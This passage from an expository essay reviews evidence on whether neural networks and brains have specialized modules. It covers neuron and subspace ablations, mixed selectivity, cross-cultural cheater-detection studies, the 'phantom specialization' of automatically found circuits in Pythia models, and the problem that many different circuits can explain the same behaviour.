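Replacing the activations of a domain's neurons with averages or zeros lowers scores on tasks in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the neurons still look specific to their domain. But they look much less necessary. Without the top neurons for one physical task, the model did other physical tasks almost as well as before. Other neurons may have compensated, or these neurons may be only a small part of what the tasks require.

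Han and colleagues' method of choosing neurons also leaves out some shared machinery. It scores neurons by how much their activity differs between two versions of a problem, so a neuron that every task needs but that does the same thing in both versions scores zero and never enters a circuit. The results are therefore evidence that models keep the information that decides between answers in fairly separate places, but not that they reason about each domain with separate machinery from start to finish.

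The last difference is between a task and a domain. Han and colleagues never tested a task with its own neurons removed, because they wanted to know whether those neurons mattered to other tasks. The 25.9-point loss shows that the neurons often did, which is evidence that they are specialized for something broader than one task. This would count against a claim that a circuit is only for, say, adding two numbers written in digits.

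Li and Subramani's tasks were mostly unrelated, apart from the two sets of science questions. The neuron circuits for those two overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, depending on the model and method, while no other pair overlapped by more than 0.19. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that related tasks share neurons.

A specificity gap therefore also depends on which other tasks the researchers include. In the invented table, the gap for addition was 45 points when capitals was the only other task. If the researchers add subtraction, and removing the subtraction circuit costs 55 points on addition, the average loss from other circuits rises from 15 to 35 points. The gap for addition falls to 25, although the addition circuit has not changed. Calling it an addition circuit was reasonable when capitals was the only other task, but "arithmetic circuit" might now be a better name. Only tests on logic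 and computer code could show whether that name is also too narrow.

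## Does the answer depend on which units are examined?

How specialized a circuit looks depends on which units it is made of and which other tasks the researchers test. Li and Subramani found hardly any specificity in circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, but much more in circuits of neurons from the same models. Examining smaller units does not always make specialization easier to see, however, because a network can keep two functions completely separate even when every one of its neurons serves both.

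### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a robot has a left wheel and a right wheel, and each wheel has a neuron whose activity sets its speed. The robot has to control how fast it moves forward, f, and how sharply it turns right, t. It does this by setting

left = f + t

right = f − t.

The forward speed is therefore half the sum of the two neurons' activities, and the turn is half their difference. If f is 3 and t is 1, the left neuron's activity is 4 and the right's is 2, so the robot curves to the right as it moves forward. A researcher who doesn't know the design removes one thing at a time.

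| What the researcher removes | Left neuron | Right neuron | Forward speed | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The left neuron | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| The right neuron | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The sum | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The difference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron disturbs both functions. Without the left neuron, the robot slows down and turns the wrong way. If the researcher instead removes the sum, by subtracting the same amount from both neurons, the robot spins on the spot, turning as sharply as before. If the researcher removes the difference, the robot drives straight ahead at the right speed. Removing the sum and the difference, each in turn, therefore reveals a perfect double dissociation that removing single neurons does not.

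On a graph with one neuron's activity along each axis, the sum and the difference lie along the two diagonals. The robot's functions therefore also lie along axes, which are rotated relative to the neurons' axes.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons, so their directions have to overlap slightly. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that rotated axes can make neurons look polysemantic without any superposition. A robot with two functions and two neurons is an example, since it doesn't have more functions than neurons.

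### Mixed neurons and shared regions in the brain

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex also serve several functions. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many neurons responded to a mixture of the pictures, their order and the kind of memory test, which is called mixed selectivity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that the activity of the whole population still carried information about the task when the researchers left out individually selective neurons. Failing to find a neuron dedicated to a function is therefore poor evidence that a region does not serve that function.

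Rotating the axes cannot separate every mixture. Suppose an animal has to press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. Let x be 1 when the first light is on and 0 when it is off, and let y do the same for the second. No weighted sum of x and y gives the right answer in all four cases. But with a neuron that is active only when both lights are on, so that its activity is xy, the answer is simply

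x + y − 2xy.

That neuron is useful because it combines the two lights, so assigning it to one of them makes no sense. Rigotti and colleagues found many neurons that responded to combinations, and this kind of response was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes. A region that works like this may be essential for several tasks without containing a module for any of them.

Patterns of activity across larger areas raise a similar problem. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were looking at faces, houses, cats, shoes and other objects. They could tell which category a person was looking at from the pattern of activity in the lower part of the temporal lobe, even when they ignored the places that responded most strongly to that category. Information about faces therefore extends well beyond the fusiform face area, which may be only the most active part of a wider pattern.

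However, the brain may not use all the information that a scan reveals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites a study in which researchers could identify an object's category from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object. Similarly, many areas could contain information about faces but contribute little to seeing them, so one area could still be especially important for seeing faces.

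In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that brains usually acquire new abilities by putting existing regions to new uses, a theory called neural reuse. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in speech but is also active in tasks that involve movement. On this view, language differs from other abilities mostly in which regions work together. A region could still be specialized for an operation, such as putting things in order, but calling it a language region would be misleading.

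Scans alone cannot show how much reuse there is. Each point in an fMRI image averages over a very large number of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same region by using different neurons within it. Two tasks can also use different neurons within the same MLP block. A system can thus look mixed at a large scale and specialized at a smaller one, the reverse of what happens in the robot.

### Does each neuron have one main job?

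Early studies of image-recognition networks looked for neurons that responded most strongly to one class of image, such as pictures of cats. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured this selectivity in each neuron, then removed neurons to see how much accuracy fell. Removing the most selective neurons reduced accuracy no more than removing the others.

Overall accuracy can hide a neuron's importance, though. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, failing on every picture of a wolf lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a neuron could be essential for recognizing wolves and still look unimportant. This objection is weaker for the ten-class networks that Morcos and colleagues also tested. Later, David Bau and colleagues found individual neurons that responded to recognizable things and also affected what a network did. So some selective neurons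 matter, but researchers have to intervene on them to show it.

Other neurons seemed to have no single preference. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such cases as evidence of superposition. They stopped studying neurons directly and trained additional networks to find more meaningful features.

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the early examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

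Cammarata thinks that neurons gain extra functions by starting to respond to things related to what they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. It has one job if the weak responses don't count or if all three count as the same subject, and several otherwise. Cammarata acknowledges this, and considers the exact number less important than why a neuron's responses go together.

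Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tried to rely less on such judgements. They grouped each neuron's responses by the circuits it took part in, looking at what activated the neuron and what later parts of the network did with its output. Most neurons had only one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were still polysemantic. They also wrote descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model. Using a description, that model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

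These findings are mostly about strong activity. To check that weak activity matters less, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear job, that is a lot of neurons to account for when explaining a single prediction.

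The same study found another reason why neurons can look specialized. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called "experts". A neuron that receives only recipes may look like a cooking neuron even if it would respond to anything. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router. This result may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which word the token is. It also doesn't directly test the 90% figure, which came from a model without a router.

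Researchers can also classify neurons by what they add to the model's output. Each MLP neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so it always pushes the stream along the same line. In research at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) classified neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

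One neuron in Llama 3.1 helps the model produce "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has one job if that job is to add "John", but at least two if its job is to help recall a particular fact. It would probably appear in circuits for both religion and computer security, so having one job does not make a neuron specific to one task.

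A single task can also involve many neurons that each have one clear job. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. There is therefore good evidence that individual neurons can have clear jobs, but those jobs are usually much smaller than the tasks for which people have proposed modules.

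### Modules that single neurons hide

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for the kind of separation that the robot has. They divided a network's activity into three parts, one for each of two tasks and one for everything else. Each part could be a group of neurons or a subspace (a set of directions). They adjusted the division until each task's part contained enough information for that task. Then they removed the parts one at a time and tested the network on new trials.

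They summarized the results in an index of double dissociation, which is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if that is negative. For example, if removing the two parts lowers performance on their own tasks by 50 and 40 percentage points and on each other's tasks by 5 and 10 points, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on 11 simple tasks. They compared the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose activity is always positive, while others used tanh neurons, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1.

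| How the researchers divided the activity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Into groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Into rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Into subspaces, with stretching as well as rotation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network separated the two tasks in directions that spanned multiple neurons. A researcher who removed only neurons would therefore conclude that the softplus network had separate parts for the two tasks and the tanh network did not. Even an automated search for the best way to group the tanh neurons reached only 0.08.

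Saha and colleagues report similar results for large image and language models, but with weaker evidence. In one image model, they looked for separate subspaces for a picture's content and artistic style. After stretching and rotation, the images nearest to a given image in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as the nearest images in the content subspace. When they used groups of neurons instead of subspaces, the ratio was only 1.1. This shows that the model keeps content and style in different directions, but the researchers did not remove either subspace to see what the model could no longer do.

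These results conflict less with Cammarata's than they seem to, and both could be right about the units they examined. In their language models, Saha and colleagues examined the residual stream, the activity that passes between layers, while Cammarata examined neurons inside the MLP blocks. An MLP neuron applies its fixed function to its own input, which favors aligning the network's functions with individual neurons. The residual stream has no similarly favored directions, because engineers could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model does.

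The tanh network also shows a limit of evidence from brain damage. Injuries destroy particular cells. If a brain kept reasoning about cheaters and reasoning about dangers in separate subspaces of the same cells, no injury would cleanly remove one and spare the other, so neuropsychologists would not find the double dissociation. Such subspaces could still be modules in Barrett and Kurzban's sense, which requires a specialized function but not a separate location, though they would lack the fixed neural architecture and characteristic breakdown on Fodor's list.

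### Training for separate parts

Whether a network has specialized parts also depends on its training. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to do five calculations with the same two numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For some of the networks, they added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes unneeded connections towards zero.

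This study examined single weights, which are even smaller units than neurons. The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much every calculation changed. They then scored how specialized the weights were, with higher scores when a weight's importance was concentrated on one calculation. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights they scored, the median score across 30 networks was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. The first block remained much less specialized, so the networks seemed to share early steps between calculations and separate the later ones.

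Shi, Ouyang and Qian also kept only the weights most important for one calculation and removed the rest. The remaining network still did that calculation well but did worse on the others. They then fed the output of the smaller network for a + b, together with a, into the one for multiplication. The pair calculated a(a + b) without further training and, with the stronger penalties, did so at least as well as the original network. This is good evidence about the parts' role, because they did the same calculations in a new arrangement.

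The design probably made specialization easier, since each calculation had its own set of outputs. Language models use the same outputs for every answer, and nobody specifies five tasks for them to keep separate. But the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained show that limiting connections can make circuits clearer in language models too.

### Do two models share a circuit?

A claim that two models have the same circuit can depend on something as minor as how a program breaks ties. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, and listed the ten most connected attention heads in each model's circuit.

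The overlap between the lists averaged 0.666, on a scale where 1 means that the lists are identical. Most of this apparent evidence for a shared circuit came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu chose among tied heads at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the models and their circuits had not changed.

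They also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random choices that favoured high-scoring groups. Even a high overlap can be uninformative without such a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same model twice, the two versions overlapped by about 0.8, but random selections of the same size in the sparse model overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

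Low overlap doesn't prove that two models work differently, either. Head 12 in one model may do a different job from head 12 in another, so comparing heads by number can miss a method that the models share.

Another test in the same study did not require matching parts between models. Some proofs combined several simple rules, and their circuits included parts that the circuits for the simple rules lacked. When Sheng and Fu removed these extra parts from the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple ones stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is evidence that the extra parts are specific to combined proofs, but it is only a single dissociation, and the combined proofs may just be easier to disrupt.

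### When the search decides the answer

Freedom to choose the units makes real modules easier to find, but it also makes false positives more likely. A rotation of the activity space of 256 neurons, the number in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, has 32,640 adjustable angles. For any two tasks, a search with this many angles might find two subspaces that seem to separate them on the trials used for the search. At a minimum, researchers need to test those subspaces on other trials.

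The test on new trials has to include an intervention as well as a prediction. Saha and colleagues did both in another set of networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. They found single directions that tracked motion and colour well, but removing one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

They also checked whether their method could produce a double dissociation where none existed. In the same networks, the index averaged 0.261 for the subspaces they had found, compared with 0.0009 for random subspaces with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 when they repeated the search with scrambled answers. A scrambling control undermined Eftekharizadeh's result, but here it supports the finding.

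A search for a separation should also find none when the tasks share machinery. Saha and colleagues tried to separate a task that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli from a version with a delay between the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was only 0.052 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network. Because the method can return a negative result, the separations it does find are much more believable.

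One part of Saha and colleagues' procedure still favours a positive result. During each search, they regularly estimated how well the current division separated the tasks and kept the version with the best estimate. Testing on new trials reduces the risk that this version was just lucky. A stricter test would use some networks to choose the type of unit, the size of the subspaces and every other setting, then apply the same procedure to networks nobody had examined.

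Even without a search algorithm, researchers can bias a search by trying heads, neurons, weights and subspaces and publishing only the one that gives a double dissociation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. Reporting failures also matters, because if Saha and colleagues had left out the result of 0.00 for groups of tanh neurons, readers would have learned that the tanh network was modular but not that removing its neurons could not have shown this.

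## Does the finding hold for other inputs, tasks, people and models?

A researcher who finds a module with one search on one set of examples doesn't yet know how far the finding extends. The researcher can check this in four ways, and a failure means something different in each.

- New inputs for the same task. A circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John should also work when the wording changes. If it doesn't, the researchers have described only part of how the model does the task.
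- A different task that should use the same mechanism. A person who can detect cheaters should be able to do more than pick the right cards. If they can't, the mechanism may be narrower than its name.
- Other people or models. A result may be true of Harvard students or of GPT-2 small and of nobody and nothing else.
- A repeated search in the same system. If a second search finds different parts, the first result was partly a matter of chance.

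### Cheaters in the Amazon

Until 2002, experiments on cheater detection had tested literate people in developed countries or in Hong Kong. Such people might have learned to spot cheaters at school or in shops. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) therefore gave the selection task to the Shiwiar, who live by hunting, fishing, foraging and gardening. No road reaches their villages, and they have no everyday contact with outsiders.

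The researchers replaced the written cards with photographs behind small doors. Each card had two doors, one for each half of the rule, and for each card people said whether they needed to open the closed door. The 21 participants each solved three problems with unfamiliar rules: a social contract, a social contract with its halves switched, and a plain description. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each card, with the cards that could reveal a cheater in bold.

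| Card | Social contract | Switched social contract | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **86%** | 38% | 86% |
| Not-P | 38% | **81%** | 38% |
| Q | 48% | **86%** | 67% |
| Not-Q | **86%** | 29% | 52% |

Between 81% and 86% of the Shiwiar chose each card that could reveal a cheater. On similar problems at Harvard, the range was 75% to 92%, and the two groups' averages differed by only one percentage point.

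These figures are for single cards, though, while most results from the selection task count only people who choose exactly the right pair. The Shiwiar often chose extra cards. Ten of them picked Q in the ordinary social contract, so at most 11 of the 21, or 52%, could have chosen exactly P and not-Q. In Cosmides's experiments with ordinary social contracts, 71% to 75% of Harvard students chose exactly that pair. Sugiyama and colleagues had expected extra choices from people who had never taken a test, because outside a classroom it is normal to look at anything interesting, such as who has been generous. That explanation is reasonable, but the two groups still performed alike only on the cards that matter for catching cheaters.

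Choices on the social contract also differed less from those on the description than the headline figures suggest. P was equally popular in both problems, and so was not-P. The main difference is that seven more people chose not-Q when the rule was a social contract. The switched rule produced a much clearer change, with most people choosing not-P and Q. But as with the students, people would also choose those cards if they read the switched sentence as a clumsy statement of the ordinary bargain.

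The study is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on literacy, schooling or life in a market economy. It is weaker evidence that a cheater detector explains the pattern better than rival theories do. Sperber and Girotto think people everywhere share an evolved ability to work out what others mean, so they would also expect the Shiwiar to resemble the students.

### Cheaters outside the selection task

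A result that holds across countries may still depend on a single task. The experiments with students, the Shiwiar, the patient R.M. and people in brain scanners all used versions of the selection task. If Sperber and Girotto are right that the task doesn't test reasoning, testing more people with it won't show how they reason.

The theory makes predictions about other tasks. Cosmides and colleagues say that the detector's function is to categorize people rather than events. It should attach the label "cheater" to a particular person, so that its owner can avoid dealing with that person again. Selection tasks don't require anyone to remember who cheated, so a memory test is a better match for the proposed function.

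In 1996 the psychologist Linda Mealey and her colleagues showed students photographs of men with short descriptions, some of which mentioned cheating. A week later, the students recognized the cheaters' faces better than the others. In 2009 Axel Buchner and his colleagues did not find better recognition, but they did find that people were better at remembering that a face belonged to a cheater, which is closer to what the theory requires.

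When Raoul Bell and Buchner replaced the stories about cheating with stories about disgusting behaviour, people had the same advantage in remembering which faces went with the stories. Bell and Buchner concluded in 2010 that people have a general advantage in remembering who is unpleasant or threatening. So the prediction about memory was partly right, but, as with the selection task, a broader ability could explain the result.

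### Where a circuit stops working

A circuit's average score can hide failures on particular inputs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the circuit for sentences about Mary and John fails systematically on some kinds of input, even though those inputs were not designed to confuse the model.

One reason may be that the model doesn't handle all such sentences in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe a study by Franco and others, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three models. The circuits fell into families according to the sentence template. A name mover head could keep its general job across templates while carrying quite different internal signals. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, so the circuit they found may be a blend of several circuits.

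Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether researchers who find a separate circuit for each kind of input can safely treat differences between the circuits as differences in how the model works.

### Circuits that only look different

The task was to copy a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model then had to produce the target word. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

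Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they appeared in the models' training text. To keep other differences small, they used only lowercase words and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth set, the control, mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They generated three batches of prompts for each set and ran ACDC, the automated search that deletes connections one at a time, on every batch in five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits (5 word sets × 3 batches × 5 models).

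The circuits passed the usual tests. Removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. Each circuit also did better than 100 random circuits of the same size.

The circuits also appeared to be specialized. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words contained more connections than circuits for common words. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. Circuits also seemed to share less as models got bigger, with the proportion of connections found for all five sets of words falling from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest.

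Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on words from the other sets.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on its own words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

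In the largest model, two circuits for different bands typically shared little more than a third of their combined connections, yet a circuit did almost as well on other words as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

The table also shows that most of the difference between circuits was unrelated to word frequency. Two searches for the same frequency band in the largest model overlapped by only 0.385. Circuits from separate searches still reached between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts when tested on each other's.

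This can happen because ACDC deletes connections one at a time. When either of two connections can do the same job alone, deleting one has little effect but makes the other essential. A tiny difference between two batches of prompts can determine which connection ACDC deletes first, and therefore which one it keeps.

The researchers looked for what the circuits had in common by testing two shared cores. One kept the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words, and a stricter one kept only those common to all five. The stricter core kept 67% of the full circuits' accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model and only 14% in the largest. In every model above 70 million parameters, the looser core closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the stricter core and the full circuits. So the circuits share nearly everything they need if a connection counts as shared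 when most of them have it, but not if all five must have it.

Another result needs more caution. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the largest model, adding the connections specific to one band to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. They describe these as connections found for only one set of words, but they also say that such connections add almost nothing. The 75.6-point gain also equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added everything outside the strict core, including many connections that several bands share. If so, it shows again that whole circuits transfer and is not separate evidence about connections found for only one set.

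### How interchangeable are they?

The averages don't show that circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more connections, including most of those in the circuits for more common words. This fits the idea that all the circuits use the same method. But a study of only common words would have missed connections that help the model copy rare ones.

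A circuit's own band also had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers regard it as an artefact of resampling, because it vanished when they replaced activity with zeros. But zeros also left the three larger models close to chance, so there was hardly any advantage left to detect. When they used averages instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the largest model it was a bigger share of the total gain than with resampling. The advantage might be an artefact, but these tests aren't enough to establish that.

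In another experiment, which did not depend on ACDC, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last word from one prompt into another and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts used words from the same band made almost no difference. However, the copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models store common and rare answers in the same format, but weaker evidence that they find them in the same way.

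The models do process rare words differently in one way, reaching their final prediction later. This happened 78% to 90% of the way through the layers when the answer was a rare word, compared with 61% to 72% when it was a common word. The researchers don't know why.

How researchers run a circuit also affects how accurate it appears. Many studies keep all of a head's outgoing connections switched on if one of the head's connections belongs to the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the strict core of the largest model, the core's accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect because connections outside it raise its measured accuracy.

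### Could the tests have found a real difference?

The test found no specialization here, but a test that never finds any would have given the same result. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case where they knew a model used two methods. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, much as in the main experiment. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give an answer it had memorized during training.

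Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from the last three layers impaired copying but not memory, while removing the MLP blocks from those layers did the reverse. This double dissociation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

The researchers then applied their usual method to these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. More importantly, the extra connections for one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can distinguish two mechanisms, at least when they are as different as attention heads and MLP blocks. Mechanisms that share most of their components would be a harder test, and they are more likely to occur in a large pretrained model.

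Bayat Makou and colleagues partly repeated the main study with a grammar task, in which a verb has to agree with its subject despite a distracting noun in between. Circuits again transferred well between common and rare words. In one of the five models, they found a statistically reliable advantage of 1.9 points for a circuit's own band.

They are careful not to generalize too far, since they studied one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the input. ACDC kept or removed each connection for all word positions at once, so it could not have detected whether rare words used the same connection at a different place in the prompt. They also did not look for specialization inside a head or an MLP block, where Li and Subramani found most of it. These limits do not undermine their main conclusion, which is only that a difference between two circuits is not enough to show a difference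 between two mechanisms.

### From Cinderella to a sandwich

The opposite mistake is to assume that a circuit does the same thing in a new task. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested this assumption with artificial versions of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop small grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little.

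The researchers first trained a program to classify transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The program also had a category for gibberish that no person would produce. They then searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made a language model's answer sound like a chosen type of aphasia. Removing one set of 101 heads reduced a Llama model's account of Cinderella to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

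The search succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations of 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any kind). By the usual standard for ablation, each set of heads it found would seem to matter for a particular aspect of language.

But when the researchers gave the damaged models the other task, only one of the 54 sets produced the intended impairment. The search had chosen this set of 31 heads in GPT-2 XL to make the sandwich instructions sound aphasic, and it also made Cinderella sound aphasic, with a classifier probability of 0.859. For the remaining sets, the highest probability was 0.213 and the median was close to zero.

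Removing most of the sets of heads did impair language in general. On a test of comprehension and repetition, the damaged models typically got 4 of 15 questions right, down from 8.5 before the damage. The impairment therefore extended to new tasks, but it was not the kind that had been used to label the heads.

A likely reason is that each search scored a set of heads on a single answer. With hundreds of heads to choose from, a search can find some combination that makes one answer count as aphasic. These answers were also fragile. Restoring one head's normal output usually ended the apparent aphasia, but mostly by turning the answer into gibberish. Even removing a random direction from the model's activity ended the apparent aphasia in at least 50 of the 54 cases.

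Another method passed the same test more often, so the classifier did not cause the failure to transfer. Instead of removing heads, the researchers subtracted the average activity for healthy speakers' transcripts from the average for patients' transcripts and added the resulting direction to the residual stream. On new prompts, the classifier detected the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for head removals in the same models. The direction came from dozens or hundreds of transcripts, so it was less likely to depend on the quirks of one answer.

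The two sets of heads for the same model and target sometimes overlapped far more than expected by chance, but removing only the shared heads never produced the intended aphasia in either task. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two sets do the same job, since circuits with different connections did the same job in the copying experiment, while sets with many heads in common did not do so here.

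Some circuits carry over to related tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Dutta and others of step-by-step reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The attention heads identified for extending a pattern, one part of the reasoning, retained over 90% accuracy on the other parts, such as copying and making decisions. This supports the claim that the heads perform an operation these parts share, but counts against calling them heads for extending patterns.

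### The same circuit in a bigger model

Researchers can use model families such as Pythia to check whether a circuit depends on a model's size. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tigges and others followed several circuits, including the one for sentences about Mary and John, through training and across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads involved changed, but the method they carried out stayed much the same.

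The circuits therefore share a role rather than specific heads. But a role is easier to match than a list of heads, because a loose enough description will fit almost anything. The study also compared whole heads, so it could not show whether the remaining differences between the circuits mattered.

All the Pythia models also learned from the same text and have similar designs, so finding the same method in several of them is a bit like testing several students from the same university. Evidence from separate model families is closer to what Sugiyama and colleagues sought by testing the Shiwiar. Gould and others provided some by finding heads in several families that produce the next item in a sequence, such as the day after Monday.

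### Does a module have to be unique?

In a very small network, researchers can test every circuit instead of searching for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 different circuits that did this without error.

They also tested two descriptions of how the network might work:

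- It checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and requires both.
- It checks for A without B and for B without A, and accepts either.

The two descriptions always give the same answer but go through different steps. Both passed a strict test. Méloux and colleagues could match each step to some of the network's neurons so that changing those neurons always had the effect the description predicted. They found 159 perfect matches across the two descriptions, so the tests did not establish where or how the network did the calculation.

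The problem may extend beyond networks with six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size, and the copying experiment suggests that real language models have the same problem.

One response is that this doesn't matter. An explanation is useful if it lets people predict what a model will do or change it in a controlled way, and several circuits may be equally useful for this. Biologists are used to different structures performing the same function. Someone who wants to know whether a model can copy rare words by the same method as common ones doesn't need a unique list of connections.

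The other response is that two incompatible explanations can't both describe what the network does. If a circuit is only one of 85 candidates, finding it gives little reason to believe that the model works that way. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria that would rule out more candidates, and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

The right response depends on what the researcher is claiming. If researchers find many circuits that copy words, they can still claim that the model has a mechanism for copying words, but they can't claim that one particular set of connections is the mechanism unless the others turn out to be worse. Similarly, if two clerks, Ada and Bo, can each process a company's invoices, an auditor who meets only Ada can correctly conclude that someone at the company handles invoices, but not that Ada is the only one who can.

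As a compromise, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most of the searches find. In their experiments this raised accuracy by about five points. It doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a search with a consistent bias will make the same mistake every time.

Repetition also can't show which of two descriptions is right when both predict the same results, as with the switched cassava rule. That requires a problem for which they predict different results.

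## How can one show what a part does and why it exists?

Removing a part can show that it is causally relevant to a behaviour, but not what causal role it plays or why it exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that even for the brain areas known to be involved in seeing faces, finding out what they compute takes explicit models and further experiments.

### What the label "name mover" predicts

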